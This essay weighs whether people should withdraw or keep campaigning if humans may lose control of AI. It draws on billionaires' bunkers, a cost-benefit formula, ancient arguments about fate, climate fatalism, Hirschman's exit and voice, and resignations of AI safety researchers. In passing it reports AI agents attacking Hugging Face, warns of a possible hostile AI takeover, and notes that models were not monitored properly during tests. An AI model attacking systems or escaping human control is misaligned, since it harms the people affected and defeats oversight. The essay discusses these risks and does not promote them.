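Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, tried to build a partly buried estate in Wanaka, New Zealand. The local authorities refused permission in 2022 because it would have spoiled a protected landscape, according to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", counting those who had only bought a house abroad.

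These preparations are weak evidence that people inside the industry think control is already lost. Exame lists war, climate disasters and public anger at the rich among the owners' other motives. A billionaire can also buy a shelter against a danger he considers very unlikely.

According to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future AI systems, put the risk that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at over 10%. That figure is alarming, but it describes a future risk, and a bunker would not save its owner from human extinction.

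### The effect on prevention

Huxiu accuses the industry's leaders of a double standard. In October 2026 Altman said that society must tolerate some bad things, such as hacking and fraud, to get the benefits of AI and leave people free to use it. Huxiu contrasts this with his private preparations and complains that ordinary people have no such way out.

Critics also worry that a shelter owner who expects to survive a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Suppose he faces a 5% chance of dying in a pandemic, and a safety law would halve it. Without a shelter, the law would cut his risk by 2.5 percentage points. With a shelter that would save him half the time, the law would cut his risk by only 1.25 points, so it would be worth half as much to him if he cared only about himself.

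The objection is weaker for an AI takeover, because a shelter would hardly reduce its owner's risk, and he would still have almost as much to gain from preventing the takeover. An owner who overestimated his bunker could lose interest in prevention, but Altman's answer to Stern suggests that Altman doesn't make this mistake. Altman also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so someone who prepares for a disaster can still argue for preventing it, though arguing for prevention doesn't show how hard he will work for it.

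Rich owners may also overestimate how well a shelter would separate them from everyone else. Douglas Rushkoff, an American writer on technology, wrote in 2018 that five wealthy men had asked him how to prepare for a collapse. One asked how to keep control of his guards once money was worthless.

Public shelters avoid part of the problem. Switzerland's bunkers have room for everyone, so its leaders have no escape that the rest of the population lacks.

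## Whether withdrawal follows if control is lost

Moving somewhere remote would probably not protect anyone from a hostile AI takeover. But people may also withdraw because they think it is too late to do anything useful, and so stop campaigning or leave jobs in AI safety to spend the time on something else. Whether this makes sense depends partly on how sure they are that nobody can recover control.

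### Working out whether to keep trying

A person who is unsure has to consider two possible situations and two responses.

| | Control is irrecoverable | Control is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Keep the time for other things | Keep the time, and leave recovery to others |
| Keep acting | Spend the time and change nothing | Spend the time and make recovery slightly more likely |

Let p be the probability that control is irrecoverable, and V the value of recovering it. Let e be the amount by which one person's effort raises the chance of recovery if recovery is possible, and c the personal cost of that effort. Acting is worth it when

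(1 − p) × e × V > c

Suppose that campaigning takes four hours a week for a year, so c is about 200 hours. Suppose also that everyone will die if control is not recovered, and would otherwise live another 43 years on average. A family of four then stands to lose about 1 million waking hours, and all eight billion people two billion times as much. The table gives the left side of the formula in hours, using invented values of e.

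| Who acts, and whom they care about | e | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company, family only | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Ordinary citizen, family only | 1 in a billion | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Ordinary citizen, everyone equally | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Ordinary citizen, each stranger a thousandth as much as a relative | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

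At each of these probabilities, an ordinary citizen should campaign if she cares about everyone equally, but not if she cares only about her family. Changing p changes the answer only in the first and last rows. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 divides the result by 50, whereas e differs by a factor of a million between the company head and the citizen, and V differs by a factor of two billion between a selfish person and an impartial one.

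The weak point of this calculation is that nobody can measure an e of one in a billion. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the impartial citizen's results fall to 1,000, 200 and 20 hours, and she should no longer campaign at p = 0.99. Her e could also be negative if, for example, a clumsy campaign discredited a good cause. She would do better to look for work whose effect she can explain than to rely on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous value.

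The formula also assumes that effort achieves nothing if control is irrecoverable. That is nearly true if an AI takeover kills everyone. Under gradual disempowerment, people might still win better treatment for those who lose their jobs, which would be a reason to act even if p = 1.

c is the cost of campaigning, not the cost of living with modern technology. A person who finds that campaigning isn't worth it has a reason to stop campaigning, but she needs some other reason to give up her phone or move to a farm.

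### The lazy argument

Some people never get as far as estimating p, because they think effort is pointless either way. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), describes an argument of this kind about a sick person:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not, whether or not you call a doctor.
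3. One or the other is your fate.
4. Calling a doctor is therefore pointless.

Greek philosophers called this the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. It troubled the Stoics, who believed that fate governs everything. Chrysippus, who led their school in the third century BC, replied that some events are fated only in combination with others. Laius, for example, cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover. The argument's first step is then false, because the patient recovers through the doctor's treatment.

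Carneades, a later philosopher who often attacked the Stoics, was not satisfied with this. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything that happens, then nothing is in our power, including whether we call a doctor. But he thought some things plainly are in our power, so he concluded that fate does not govern everything. Like Chrysippus, he did not support idleness.

A lazy argument about AI is that if people are going to regain control, they will do so without me, and if they aren't, I can't help. The first half repeats the mistake about the doctor, because people regain control only if somebody acts to regain it. The second half is true only after the point of no return, so anyone who uses the argument has to show separately that we have passed it.

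Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote his own book on fate around AD 200, pointed out that one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. If fate governs everything, people who wrongly believe they have a choice lose nothing, since they would have acted the same way regardless. If it doesn't, people who wrongly believe they have no choice will neglect things they could have done. The first table above makes a similar comparison, except that a person who campaigns in vain loses the 200 hours.

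### How fatalism can make itself true

The belief that it is too late can reduce e as well as raise p. Suppose control can still be recovered, but only if 50 of a company's 100 leading researchers refuse to build its next model. If 60 of them keep working because they think refusing is hopeless, the other 40 will achieve nothing by refusing. The 60 will probably then think they were right.

Jacob Coxon described something similar when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation thread, which appeared in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, and so believe they must build the technology themselves. He asked other researchers whether they should really keep their heads down because it is happening anyway. This kind of fatalism leads people to keep working on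 the technology they fear rather than withdraw from it.

Researchers have studied fatalism about climate change more directly. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Using surveys from many countries, Adam Mayer and Keith Smith found in 2019 that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. That could partly be because fatalism gives people who don't want to pay an excuse. Experiments avoid this problem. Erika Salomon and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who read that individuals cannot affect climate change intended to save less energy than people who read that they can.

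Frightening people has more mixed effects than making them fatalistic. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information made people 12% more willing to share a climate message online. But none of the methods got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

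*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) offers an anecdote about AI, in which a leading alignment researcher had become less motivated after hearing Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat that every plan would fail. One anecdote can't show how common this is, and lower motivation doesn't mean giving up. The climate studies also mostly measure small personal sacrifices, whereas AI researchers have careers, colleagues and salaries that keep them working whatever they believe.

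### Leaving quietly or in protest

People who work for an AI company can influence it far more than its customers can, so whether they leave, and how, matters more. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). He argued that loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain.

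Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice: when dissatisfied people leave, fewer remain to push for improvement. He suggested that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to fight for better trains had switched to lorries. An AI company could similarly face less pressure from within if its most worried researchers left quietly and the others carried on.

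Hirschman also saw that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose work affects everybody. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools, and a researcher who resigns from OpenAI still lives in a world with its models. He thought that anyone in this position who leaves should do so in protest and continue the fight from outside.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) describes an open letter in which current and former staff complained that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The company released people from those agreements after the press reported on them.

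Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter, quoted in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, that "the world is in peril". Rather than campaign about that danger, he left to devote himself to poetry, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

### Coxon's resignation

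Coxon's departure was much more public. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

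His posts had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says they led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. Safety researchers at Anthropic and Google also announced that week that they were resigning, and members of Congress from both parties called for action, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that Congress could not rush into it.

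Coxon's exit seems to have strengthened voice inside the companies. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in a message quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who had no plans to leave began to state their fears publicly, and some urged their executives to pause. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that exit and voice had also worked together at the end of East Germany, where the people who fled in 1989 encouraged those who stayed to demonstrate.

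It is harder to say how much of what followed was due to Coxon. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation and Altman agreed within hours, but said OpenAI had been discussing the idea for weeks. Agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and detailed reports on the attack came out only two weeks before Coxon resigned. Also in July, hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow AI development. Coxon probably brought forward a debate that was already starting and introduced it to many people who had never heard of the letter, which is still far more than most people achieve by leaving a job.

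He forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any of them would have vested. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He kept his OpenAI shares, and when a Stanford professor asked him that month why he didn't give them away, he answered, "I like money, bro". A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

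NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that in the same conversation he said he was not sure he had been right to leave and might have had more effect by staying to do safety research. But on 19 November, in an interview at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, he argued that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). So he remains unsure about e, but neither answer involves giving up. He has not renounced the technology either, and advises ordinary people to keep using chatbots, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

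### Staying to reduce the risk

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His remark comes from a set of interviews whose organisers admit that their interviewees are not a representative sample.

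Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang made a similar choice at OpenAI. Wang and 1,385 other people signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who credits the three with central roles in that letter and in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, part of what the public knows about the attack comes from the work of people who stayed.

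OpenAI dismissed all three in the autumn. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They say in the Journal's article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had warned the company about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either way the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking.

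Employees who speak up may also have no effect. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, 2026). David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety systems team, left after concluding that the company published warnings about dangerous models but went on training and releasing them (Infobae, *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias*, 2026). OpenAI told Infobae that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

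Hirschman described a trap in which the more harm an organisation threatens to do, the more its worried members feel they must stay to prevent the worst. A researcher can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her resign and telling a colleague. For example, she might decide to resign if her company releases a model that failed the company's own safety tests.

Being ready to leave can also give her complaints more weight. Coxon believes the companies talk about slowing down mainly to keep staff from leaving en masse. If so, employees have power because they might leave, but each loses that power by leaving. A researcher who doesn't work on safety and is easy to replace gives up less by leaving than one who runs the safety tests.

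### The best case for withdrawal

Most people do not work for an AI company. Suppose a nurse with two small children thinks AI will probably kill everyone within five years. She has four free hours a week and no special knowledge or connections. Her e is so small that she can't tell whether it is above or below zero. If she normally spends two hours every evening with her children, campaigning for 200 hours a year would take more than a quarter of that time, in what she thinks are probably their last five years.

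It seems reasonable for her to spend the time with her children, or on her faith or a craft she loves. These things are worth doing for their own sake, whatever happens afterwards. A patient with an incurable cancer may likewise refuse a treatment with a very small chance of success in order to have better months at home, and few people would call that irrational or weak.

C. S. Lewis gave similar advice in his 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He wrote that if an atomic bomb was going to kill everyone, people should be doing sensible and human things when it came, such as praying, teaching, listening to music and bathing the children. He pointed out that all his readers would die someday even without the bomb. His advice to carry on with ordinary life rather than withdraw from it therefore holds whether or not control is lost.

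Everyone leaves most causes to other people, because nobody has time for all of them, and the nurse already does her share for others at the hospital. So it is a weak objection that she doesn't help with campaigns she would benefit from. A better objection is that people are bad judges of their own influence, especially when a low estimate excuses them from effort. She could at least vote, sign a petition or write one letter to her representative. These take an hour or so, and a small e is enough to justify a small c.

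### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky thinks the odds are far worse than most people do, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. On 1 April 2022, he published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Despite the date, he meant most of it seriously. He argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time, and that people struggle to keep going when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, meaning after a better attempt to survive. He explicitly rejected the idea that dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting it.

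He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If P is the probability of survival, the odds are P / (1 − P), and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance from one in a million to two in a million adds about one bit. So does raising it from one third to one half, which doubles the odds from 1:2 to 1:1. In the formula at the start of this section, however, the second improvement is worth about 167,000 times as much as the first, because e is that much larger.

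The difference doesn't matter to someone choosing between two projects with known effects, because the project that raises the probability more also raises the odds more. It does matter to the nurse, who is choosing between a project and her children. The formula lets her compare what she would achieve with what she would give up. From a bit of dignity, she can learn only that she would improve the odds by a certain proportion. Yudkowsky gives people who have decided to work on the problem a way to stay motivated, but he doesn't show that everyone should work on it.

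The post is meant to keep people from giving up. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about survival but see no good way to achieve it often do nothing, when they could still do whatever has the best chance. They may become too depressed to get up, or spend a high salary on short-term pleasures. This is a fair description of despair, but it doesn't fit the nurse, who has chosen something she values.

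Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's aim but finds his phrase depressing, because it suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers the card-game expression "playing to your outs". A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Several readers answered that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways people might survive AI. Someone convinced that only one plan can work may do something reckless for it and ruin other people's better plans. Ladish replied that most violent or extreme plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that people with no good plan should spend their time looking for one.

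### Withdrawing for other reasons

Withdrawal can be worthwhile whether or not control has been lost. If a person's life would be better overall with less technology, she should live with less, whatever the value of p. Adams and the Amish, for example, have reasons for limiting technology that don't depend on p.

Whitacre's hope of preserving skills for other people depends on humans being able to regain control, or at least surviving with some freedom. If AI were certain to decide everything from now on, nobody would get the chance to relearn those skills.

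A person can both withdraw and act politically, although the first table in this section assumed she had to choose. In the trial by Castelo and colleagues, people who blocked the internet on their phones cut their screen time by 153 minutes a day. Someone who kept that up for a year, without moving to other screens, would save about 930 hours, more than four times as long as the campaign in the example takes. Even half that saving would let her campaign every week and still have more free time than before.

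The two conflict when someone gives up the means of reaching other people. Coxon could address millions because he was on X, and Mark Hurst stayed online partly to reach people. A campaigner without a smartphone can still vote, write to her representative and speak against a data centre at a council meeting. If she also gives up email, she will have to rely on others to tell her when the meeting is.
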